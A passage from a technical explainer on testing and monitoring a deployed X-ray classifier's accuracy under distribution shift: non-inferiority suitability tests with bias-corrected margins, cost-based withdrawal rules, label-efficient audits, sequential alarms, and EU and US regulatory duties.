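| CIFAR-10.1 | 60% | 26% | 17% | 96% |
| Tissue slides | 11% | 1% | 1% | 77% |

With larger samples, D3M caught all of these drops. The 10% significance level in these tests limits only the rate of false alarms, not how often the test misses a drop. The monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses "no harmful shift" as its null hypothesis. This is reasonable for a model already in use, where each false alarm interrupts the work. Before deployment, however, the hospital mainly needs to limit false approvals.

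A non-inferiority test does this by reversing the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the new option is worse by more than a margin, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to approve it. The test comes from medicine, and the US Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on it, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). For the suitability filter, let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ be the expected values of $c(x)$ on source and target data. The hypotheses are

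$$H_0: \mu_T < \mu_S - m \qquad H_1: \mu_T \ge \mu_S - m$$

Pouget and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which allows the two datasets to have different sizes and variances. With sample averages $\hat\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and sample sizes $n$, it computes

$$t = \frac{\hat\mu_T - \hat\mu_S + m}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2/n_T + \sigma_S^2/n_S}}$$

and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if $t$ is above about 1.65.

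Suppose the test set and the user data have 1,000 X-rays each, the probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points in both, and the margin is five points. The denominator is then 0.9 points. If the average is 90% on the test set and 88% on the user data, $t$ is 3/0.9, or about 3.4, and the verdict is "suitable". An equivalent method is to compute a 90% confidence interval for the drop and check that all of it is below the margin:

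| Average on user data | Estimated drop | 90% interval for the drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 points | 0.5 to 3.5 | Suitable |
| 86% | 4 points | 2.5 to 5.5 | Inconclusive |
| 80% | 10 points | 8.5 to 11.5 | Inconclusive |

The second verdict is "inconclusive" because the data are consistent with both a drop of three points and one of more than five. With 10,000 X-rays in each set, the same averages would give an interval of 3.5 to 4.5 points and a "suitable" verdict. In the last row, more X-rays would almost certainly not change the verdict, because the data are strong evidence of an unacceptable drop. The test's only possible conclusion is "suitable", so both cases are labeled "inconclusive".

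Medical trials have a similar problem. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* describes a trial that compared antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis. Surgery did better by 27 points (95% interval 21 to 33), yet under the standard reporting rules the result counts as inconclusive. The hospital should therefore look at the interval as well as the test result.

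The interval doesn't show why the estimate fell. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same shift in the data can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the system that prepares the model's inputs. They reproduce each kind of change on labeled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. If the second hospital's export software had cropped its X-rays, for example, fixing the software might be enough to make the model acceptable.

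### Correcting the margin

The t-test compares estimated accuracies, while the hospital cares about true ones. Let the bias on a dataset be the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy, so that a positive bias means the estimate is too high:

$$b_S = \mu_S - \text{acc}_S, \qquad b_T = \mu_T - \text{acc}_T$$

The model is acceptable if $\text{acc}_T \ge \text{acc}_S - m$. Replacing each true accuracy with its estimate minus the bias gives

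$$\mu_T - b_T \ge \mu_S - b_S - m$$

$$\mu_T \ge \mu_S - (m + b_S - b_T)$$

The t-test should therefore use the corrected margin

$$m' = m + b_S - b_T$$

(The paper's definition and lemma give the bias opposite signs. This section uses the lemma's sign, which leads to the paper's formula for the margin.) Pouget and colleagues prove that with this margin, the probability of approving a model whose accuracy has fallen by more than $m$ is at most the significance level. The proof assumes that the estimates for individual images are independent and normally distributed. The normality assumption matters little with large samples, but correlated images can make the formula understate the standard error. If each patient contributes four nearly identical X-rays, 1,000 images carry about as much information as 250, and the true standard error is twice what the formula gives.

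Suppose the margin is 0.05, the source bias is zero and the target bias is 0.06. The corrected margin is then −0.01, so the model's estimated accuracy must be at least one point higher on the user data than on the test data. The regression overestimates accuracy at the second hospital by six points, so a model that is equally accurate at both hospitals will look six points better at the second and will usually pass.

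If the hospital ignores the bias and keeps the margin of five points, a model whose accuracy has fallen by eight points will appear to have lost only two. The table shows how often the uncorrected test would approve it, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points as before:

| Images in each dataset | Largest estimated drop that passes | Approval rate for the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 points | 28% |
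| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 96% |
| 10,000 | 4.5 points | over 99% |

The nominal limit on false approvals is 5% in every row. Collecting more unlabeled images makes false approvals more frequent, because it reduces the random error that sometimes kept the model from passing.

Reversing the null hypothesis doesn't protect against this. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* gives two reasons why finding no significant difference proves little: the sample may be too small, or the study may be unable to detect a real difference. A non-inferiority test addresses only the sample-size problem. If the 12 signals don't respond to a shift, the two averages will be nearly equal, and a large enough sample will give a "suitable" verdict whatever the true accuracy is.

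Large biases do no harm if they are equal. The direct form of the difference of confidences assumes that they are, which is why the filter compares two estimates even though the true accuracy on the test set is known. In the experiments of Guillory and colleagues, however, the direct form was off by 7.2 points on average for natural shifts of ImageNet, and nearly all the estimates were too high. If the filter's regression had the same bias there, a margin of five points would become about −2. If the target bias is negative, the corrected margin is wider than $m$, so the uncorrected test is safe but rejects some good models.

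### Results on satellite images, cells and comments

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three collections from WILDS: satellite images, microscope images of cells, and online comments. They divided the data into parts, such as images from particular years or regions, and treated each part in turn as a new user's data. They divided the remaining source data into 15 subsets and used every ordered pair of them as the fitting set and the test set. They used three classifiers per collection, trained with different random seeds.

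They set the margin to zero, so a model counted as acceptable only if it was at least as accurate on the user data as on the test set. They didn't correct the margin for bias, because it is hard to get a reliable figure for the target bias. The results at a significance level of 5% were:

| User data | Correct verdicts | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, no shift | 81.8% | 2.7% |
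| Satellite images, shifted | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images, no shift | 100% | 0% |
| Cell images, shifted | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Comments, no shift | 93.3% | 0.2% |

The false approval rate, the share of unacceptable cases that got a "suitable" verdict, was below 5% in every row, even without the correction. For the shifted cell images, though, the 95% confidence interval extends almost nine points in either direction. The filter did well on cells partly because accuracy varied widely across the data, which makes acceptable and unacceptable cases easy to tell apart.

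The 91.9% figure is less impressive than it looks because unacceptable cases outnumbered acceptable ones by nearly three to one among the shifted satellite images. A filter that always returned "inconclusive" would have been right almost 75% of the time. Given those proportions, 91.9% correct verdicts and a false approval rate of 1.8% imply that the filter failed to approve roughly a quarter of the acceptable cases and that about 7% of its approvals were wrong. A hospital that has just received a "suitable" verdict cares more about this 7% than about the false approval rate. The significance level doesn't limit the share of approvals that are wrong, and that share would be higher if fewer of the cases were acceptable.

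The satellite tests consisted of nearly 29,000 experiments, including those without a shift. The filter never approved the model in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than three points lower on the user data than on the test set. All the wrong approvals involved smaller drops. The filter approved the model over 80% of the time when accuracy was more than three points higher on the user data, and every time when it was more than six points higher.

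These are good results, but they provide less evidence than the number of experiments suggests. The experiments cover only 138 combinations of classifier and user data (three classifiers and 46 sets of user data), each repeated with 210 pairs of source subsets. They also involve a fairly easy shift, on which average thresholded confidence had done far better than on the new subtypes in BREEDS. The table's results for comments come only from unshifted data.

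A margin of zero also makes large drops easy to catch. If accuracy falls by eight points and the regression underestimates the drop by three, the estimated drop is five points, and a filter with no margin will reject the model. With a margin of five points, the same estimate would be exactly at the limit. The hospital would therefore need accurate estimates for drops of five to ten points, where overconfidence is often greater, and the experiments with a margin of zero don't test whether the estimates are accurate enough for that.

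### Finding the target bias takes labels

The guarantee requires the target bias, and finding it takes labels from the second hospital, or an assumption about the shift strong enough to identify the true accuracy. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that without a good figure for the bias, the filter offers no guarantee on false approvals. They suggest that the model's owner regularly collect a small labeled sample from a potential user and estimate the bias from it:

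$$\hat b_T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( c(x_i) - \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] \big)$$

This applies the labeled correction from the language model example to the margin. The sample has to be random, because if the radiologists label only the X-rays they find easy, the estimated bias can be far too low.

A small sample also adds random error to the estimated bias, which the guarantee doesn't cover because it assumes the bias is known. With 100 labeled X-rays, the standard error of the bias could easily be three points. If a model's accuracy has fallen by exactly five points and each dataset has 1,000 unlabeled images, the test should approve the model 5% of the time. But if the hospital treats the estimated bias as exact, the test will approve the model about 32% of the time. Including the standard error of the bias in the denominator of $t$ solves the problem, though the hospital will then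 get more "inconclusive" verdicts.

Once the hospital has labels, it can run a non-inferiority test on them without any signals or regression. Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 90% at both hospitals and the first hospital's figure is precise. About 220 randomly chosen labeled X-rays are then enough for an 80% chance of approval with a margin of five points. The filter can reduce this number. If the regression overstates every image's probability by the same amount, the probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the batch of unlabeled images is very large, about 125 labels would be enough. That reduction would be useful if each label takes a specialist ten minutes, but a filter that needed no labels would save the work of labeling all 220.

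If the second hospital has no labels, it could use a cautious guess of the filter's bias. If the developer has measured the bias at several other hospitals and never found more than three points, the second hospital could subtract three points from its margin and run the test with the remaining two. This assumes that its shift is no worse than theirs. Rosenfeld and Garg tried a fixed allowance of this kind on other estimators, and it fell slightly short of the intended level of safety on new datasets.

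### Other limits of a "suitable" verdict

Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and say it doesn't address other kinds of shift, such as label shift. But even covariate shift can create a bias, because the regression's probabilities, like any calibrated confidence, may be right only on average over the first hospital's mix of patients.

The verdict also concerns only average accuracy. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients at each hospital have a rare disease, and the classifier recognizes 40 of them at the first hospital but only 10 at the second. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by three points, so "suitable" is the correct verdict with a five-point margin. Pouget and colleagues warn that the filter isn't meant for applications where each individual prediction has to be reliable. They suggest one could adapt it to compare accuracy between groups of patients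 by testing whether the difference is within a margin in both directions. Each group would need enough images for its own estimate, and the regression could have a different bias in each.

The margin is relative to accuracy on the test set, so a classifier that is 60% accurate at the first hospital is "suitable" for the second if it is 60% accurate there too. The second hospital should therefore check whether the accuracy the developer measured on labeled data is high enough for its own use.

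The filter also depends on everyone involved being honest. A seller could choose unusually difficult test images. If the model's average estimated accuracy on those images is 84% instead of 90%, user data with an average of 82% will pass a test that allows a five-point drop, even though the true drop from ordinary images is about eight points. A clinic that wants quick approval could submit only its clearest scans. Pouget and colleagues consider cheating by users unlikely because users want a model that works for them, but a seller has less reason to be careful. The second hospital could ask an independent laboratory to choose the test set.

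Finally, the significance level applies to one test of one model. If the hospital tests ten unacceptable models from different companies, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Using a significance level of 0.5% for each test keeps this chance below 5%. The same problem arises if the hospital collects more X-rays and tests again after an "inconclusive" result, or repeats the test every month after deployment. For a hospital that wants to add data in stages, Pouget and colleagues point to the O'Brien–Fleming and Pocock methods from clinical trials, which set a stricter limit at each stage to keep the overall rate of false approvals at the chosen level.

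## Deciding when to withdraw a model already in use

After the second hospital approves the X-ray classifier, it gets a new batch of unlabeled images every week and has to keep deciding whether to leave the model in use. In 2023, Trivedi and colleagues wrote that models whose performance falls below an acceptable tolerance should be "temporarily pulled from production". But they only compared estimators on shifted photographs and didn't propose a rule for when to withdraw a model. Withdrawing the model whenever its estimated accuracy is below the tolerance would ignore both the uncertainty of the estimate and the consequences of a wrong decision.

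### A rule based on costs

Let $a$ be the tolerance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Assume for now that the error is normally distributed and zero on average. If the hospital considered every accuracy equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), the probability that the model is unacceptable is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a - \widehat{\text{acc}}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With a tolerance of 80%, an estimate of 83% and a standard deviation of six points, $p$ is $\Phi(-0.5)$, or about 31%.

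Now let $r$ be the cost of keeping an unacceptable model divided by the cost of withdrawing an acceptable one. Keeping the model has an expected cost of $pr$, and withdrawing it has an expected cost of $1 - p$, so the hospital should withdraw if

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

If keeping a bad model is five times as costly, the limit is 17%. The hospital should therefore withdraw the model even though its estimated accuracy is above the tolerance. The table shows the lowest estimate at which it should keep the model:

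| Cost ratio $r$ | Error of 6 points | Error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 83.3% |

An imprecise estimator can lead a hospital to withdraw good models. If keeping an inadequate model is 20 times as harmful as withdrawing an adequate one, and the estimator has an error of six points, the hospital would usually withdraw a model that is really 88% accurate. The ratio depends on what replaces the model. If radiologists read every X-ray anyway, withdrawing the model does little harm. The rule also treats a model with 79% accuracy as no worse than one with 50%. A hospital could refine it by counting more harm the further accuracy falls below the required level.

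The flat prior also affects $p$. If earlier audits suggest an accuracy of about 88%, give or take four points, combining that with the new estimate lowers $p$ from 31% to under 3%, and the hospital should keep the model. But old audits are good evidence only if little has changed since, so the hospital should give them much less weight in the month after a new scanner arrives.

The least realistic assumption is that the estimate's error averages zero, because confidence-based estimates are usually too high under distribution shift. If this estimate is typically five points too high, the most likely accuracy is 78% and $p$ is 63%.

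Using more unlabeled images barely helps. Suppose the weekly batch has 100 images whose confidences have a standard deviation of 20 points. Sampling error is then two points, and the rest of the six-point error comes from a bias that varies from one shift to another. With 10,000 images, sampling error falls to 0.2 points, but the total error falls only from 6.0 to 5.7 points, and $p$ falls from 31% to 30%.

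### Auditing with labels

The hospital can also pay for labels before it decides. If a radiologist labels 400 randomly chosen X-rays and the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is two percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about four points. If the model gets 332 right, its measured accuracy is 83%, the same as the label-free estimate. But the probability that the model is unacceptable is now only about 7%, so the hospital should keep it.

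This result doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on the kind of shift, as long as the sample is random and the labels are right. At ten minutes per image, though, the audit takes 67 hours. One way to reduce the work is to label more of the images on which the model is likely to be wrong, then correct for having chosen them more often. This is importance sampling:

$$\widehat{\text{err}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \ne y_i] \cdot \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

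where $p(x_i)$ is the chance of drawing image $x_i$ at random and $q(x_i)$ is the chance of drawing it under the chosen scheme.

For example, suppose the model has low confidence on 100 of 1,000 X-rays. The hospital labels 50 of those and 50 of the other 900, and finds 20 mistakes in the low-confidence group and one in the other. Low-confidence images make up 10% of all the X-rays but 50% of the labeled ones, so each mistake in that group counts as 0.2 (10%/50%). Each mistake in the other group counts as 1.8 (90%/50%). The estimated error rate is (20 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/100, or 5.8%, while the uncorrected rate would be 21%.

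*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this with stratified sampling. The method divides the data into groups, for instance by predicted class, gives each group a share of the labels proportional to its size, and uses importance sampling within each group. The two researchers, who work at Amazon, tested it on five public datasets and one proprietary dataset. For some of the tests, the table gives the method's relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method, with the same number of labels.

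| Data | Model accuracy | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit card defaults | 81.1% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Breast cancer records | 97.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary records | 99.6% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

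An efficiency of 1.66 means that about 240 chosen labels are as good as 400 random ones. The gains were largest for models that are almost always right, where a random sample contains few or no mistakes. A hospital whose tolerance is 80% should expect gains closer to those for CIFAR-10 and credit cards. The figures are also for selected groupings and settings, and a hospital has to choose its own before it has the labels to compare the options.

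A poor confidence score can make the audit less efficient, but it doesn't bias the result, provided every image has some chance of being selected. If the model is confidently wrong, its mistakes are among images the hospital seldom labels, and each mistake the hospital finds gets a large weight, so the estimate varies a lot from sample to sample. This may be why importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling on the breast cancer records.

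If labels arrive in several rounds, each round can guide the next. On the handwritten digits, an adaptive form of importance sampling had an efficiency of 12.8 with 1,400 labels, compared with 9.3 for the combined method. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) defines active testing, a related approach, as choosing informative examples to label in order to evaluate a model. An early version repeatedly retrained a second model to guide the choice, which takes a lot of computation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes a later version for language models that avoids the retraining. The paper also criticizes a method that turns each question into a true-or-false one and uses only the first token, because this doesn't match how models write longer answers.

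### Testing every week

If the hospital tests for a drop every week at the 5% level, a model that hasn't changed still has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

and the expected number is 2.6. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each week's test uses a level of about 0.1%. This limits the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. But with a standard error of two points, the estimated drop that triggers an alarm rises from 3.3 to 6.2 points. The hospital also has to fix the number of tests in advance.

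A confidence sequence avoids fixing the number. It is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, built so that all of them contain the true value with a chosen probability. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes how Podkopaev and Ramdas used one to monitor a model with labels. Let $L_t$ be the lower bound on the model's average error rate since deployment, $U_0$ an upper bound on its error rate on source data, and $m$ the margin. The monitor raises an alarm when

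$$L_t > U_0 + m$$

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities, for any kind of shift.

However, the average since deployment can hide a recent failure. Say the model's error rate is 10% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 25%. With a margin of five points, the limit is 15%, and another 20 weeks pass before even the true average exceeds it. The hospital could restart the average every month or two and divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the restarts.

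*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead monitors a changing risk by betting against the claim that the model is acceptable. In a simple version, a fund starts at 1, and after each labeled prediction the hospital multiplies it by 0.8 if the model was right and by 1.8 if it was wrong. At an error rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1, so the fund isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the hospital checks. If the error rate rises to 40%, the fund reaches 20 after about 30 labels, and at 30% it takes about 150. A long run of correct predictions nearly empties the fund and delays a later alarm, so this version also needs restarts.

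### Alarms with few labels or none

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a confidence sequence with the labeled correction from the language model example. At each step, a second model labels 15 inputs, and one true label helps correct that model's bias. In a test with increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images, the monitored network's error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor without labels never raised one.

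The saving of about 40 labels is modest, and the researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high. In a second test, on a language model that answered questions, the two alarms came about 220 and 250 steps after the crossing. Better labeling models shortened the delay.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, built an alarm for cases where no labels arrive. A second model, trained on source data, predicts the size of the monitored model's error on each input. The researchers choose the threshold on these predictions that best separates large errors from small ones, then track the share of new inputs above it. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if inputs with small errors land above the threshold no more often than they did on the source data.

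They trained a model for each US state on 2014 census records and tested it on the other states and on records up to 2018. The alarm caught 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 records after the shift began. About 2% of alarms were false. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, since any increase in error counted as harmful. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors caught only 1%. Sequential corrections only account for random error, so they can't help when the second model's predictions don't respond to a shift.

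Waiting for these alarms can also keep a bad model in use longer than the cost rule allows. An alarm at the 5% level requires strong evidence that the model has become unacceptable, but a hospital with a cost ratio of five should withdraw the model once the probability that it is unacceptable reaches 17%. A label-free alarm is better used to trigger an audit. A false alarm then means collecting 400 labels rather than losing a good model. Even without correction for repeated testing, 2.6 false alarms a year would require about 1,040 labels, compared with 20,800 for weekly audits.

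If the audit leads the hospital to withdraw the model temporarily, the hospital needs a rule for bringing it back. Restoring the model as soon as the weekly estimate rises above the limit could lead to switching it on and off every few weeks. It would be safer to fix the cause first and then require the model to pass a new audit or approval test.

### Fraud and radar

The audits can't depend entirely on alarms, because some failures don't trigger any. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested three proxies for performance on 590,540 online payments: changes in the model's scores, changes in the input features, and the model's uncertainty. The author, Oleg Solozobov, divided six months of payments into a reference month and five test months, then altered the test months. When the features changed, whether or not the labels changed too, the proxies' combined score detected it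 in all five months. When he relabeled frauds as legitimate payments and left the features the same, it detected nothing. By the last month, the model's F1 was 0.8%, compared with 14.2% without the relabeling, but the three proxies had the same values in both cases.

The perfect detection rate for changed features is also less useful than it sounds. In the first test month, added noise triggered a detection even though F1 was 17.9% with the noise and 17.8% without it, so the model hadn't become worse. Solozobov also defined detection by comparing each altered month with the same month unaltered, which a bank can't do. He concludes that monitoring without labels also requires periodic checks against true outcomes. For the hospital, this means scheduling some audits even without an alarm.

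A simple check can sometimes justify withdrawal without labels for individual images. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* proves that the error rate is at least as large as the distance between the mix of predicted classes and the mix of true ones. With two classes, this distance is the difference between the predicted and true shares of positives. If 20% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia but the classifier predicts it for 45%, at least 25% of its predictions are wrong. Its accuracy is then at most 75%, below the 80% tolerance, regardless of its confidence.

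This check requires a reliable figure for the current prevalence, because 45% could be correct during an outbreak. Passing the check also doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia in 20% of patients may be diagnosing the wrong ones.

The radar researchers intend their estimates to trigger retraining. With five classes, their optimal transport methods had balanced errors of 6.2 and 9.5 points. Even the more accurate method is about as imprecise as the estimate in the withdrawal example, so a hospital with similar errors would still need an audit in many borderline cases.

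### Practice and law

In finance, a common monitoring measure is the population stability index, which compares how the model's scores are distributed now with how they were distributed before. If $s_b$ and $t_b$ are the old and new shares of scores in band $b$, it is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (t_b - s_b) \log \frac{t_b}{s_b}$$

Many firms treat a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift. For example, if the share of loans scored as risky rises from 10% to 30%, the index is 0.27. The bank can't tell from the index whether the model has become less accurate or is correctly finding more risky borrowers. Solozobov notes that such thresholds have no known error rates. He also describes shadow deployment, in which a candidate model runs alongside the current one before replacing it. Keeping an older model running in the same way would make a withdrawal easier.

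None of the studies discussed in this section describes an organization stopping or rolling back a real model because of an accuracy estimate made without labels. The researchers replayed stored data or simulated a deployment, and they had the true labels to check the results. Real cases may exist, since companies have little reason to publish such decisions, but these studies don't show how well the estimates work when a real withdrawal depends on them.

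The EU's AI Act requires both monitoring and withdrawal, but these provisions don't set a general accuracy limit. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must actively and systematically collect and analyze relevant performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The wording isn't limited to labeled data, so a provider could reasonably include label-free estimates in its monitoring. But those estimates may not be enough to show compliance, especially as they can miss a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

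According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has "reason to consider" that its high-risk system doesn't conform to the EU AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A large fall in estimated accuracy could plausibly be such a reason, but the article doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and falling below one hospital's tolerance isn't necessarily a breach of the Act. This duty begins on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

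In US banking, Solozobov finds a similar gap in the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance, which calls for ongoing validation against outcomes but doesn't define what evidence is adequate when those outcomes arrive late. The FDA's regulation on medical device corrections and removals, 21 CFR Part 806, requires manufacturers to report within ten working days if they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health. It sets no accuracy threshold and doesn't address estimates made without labels.
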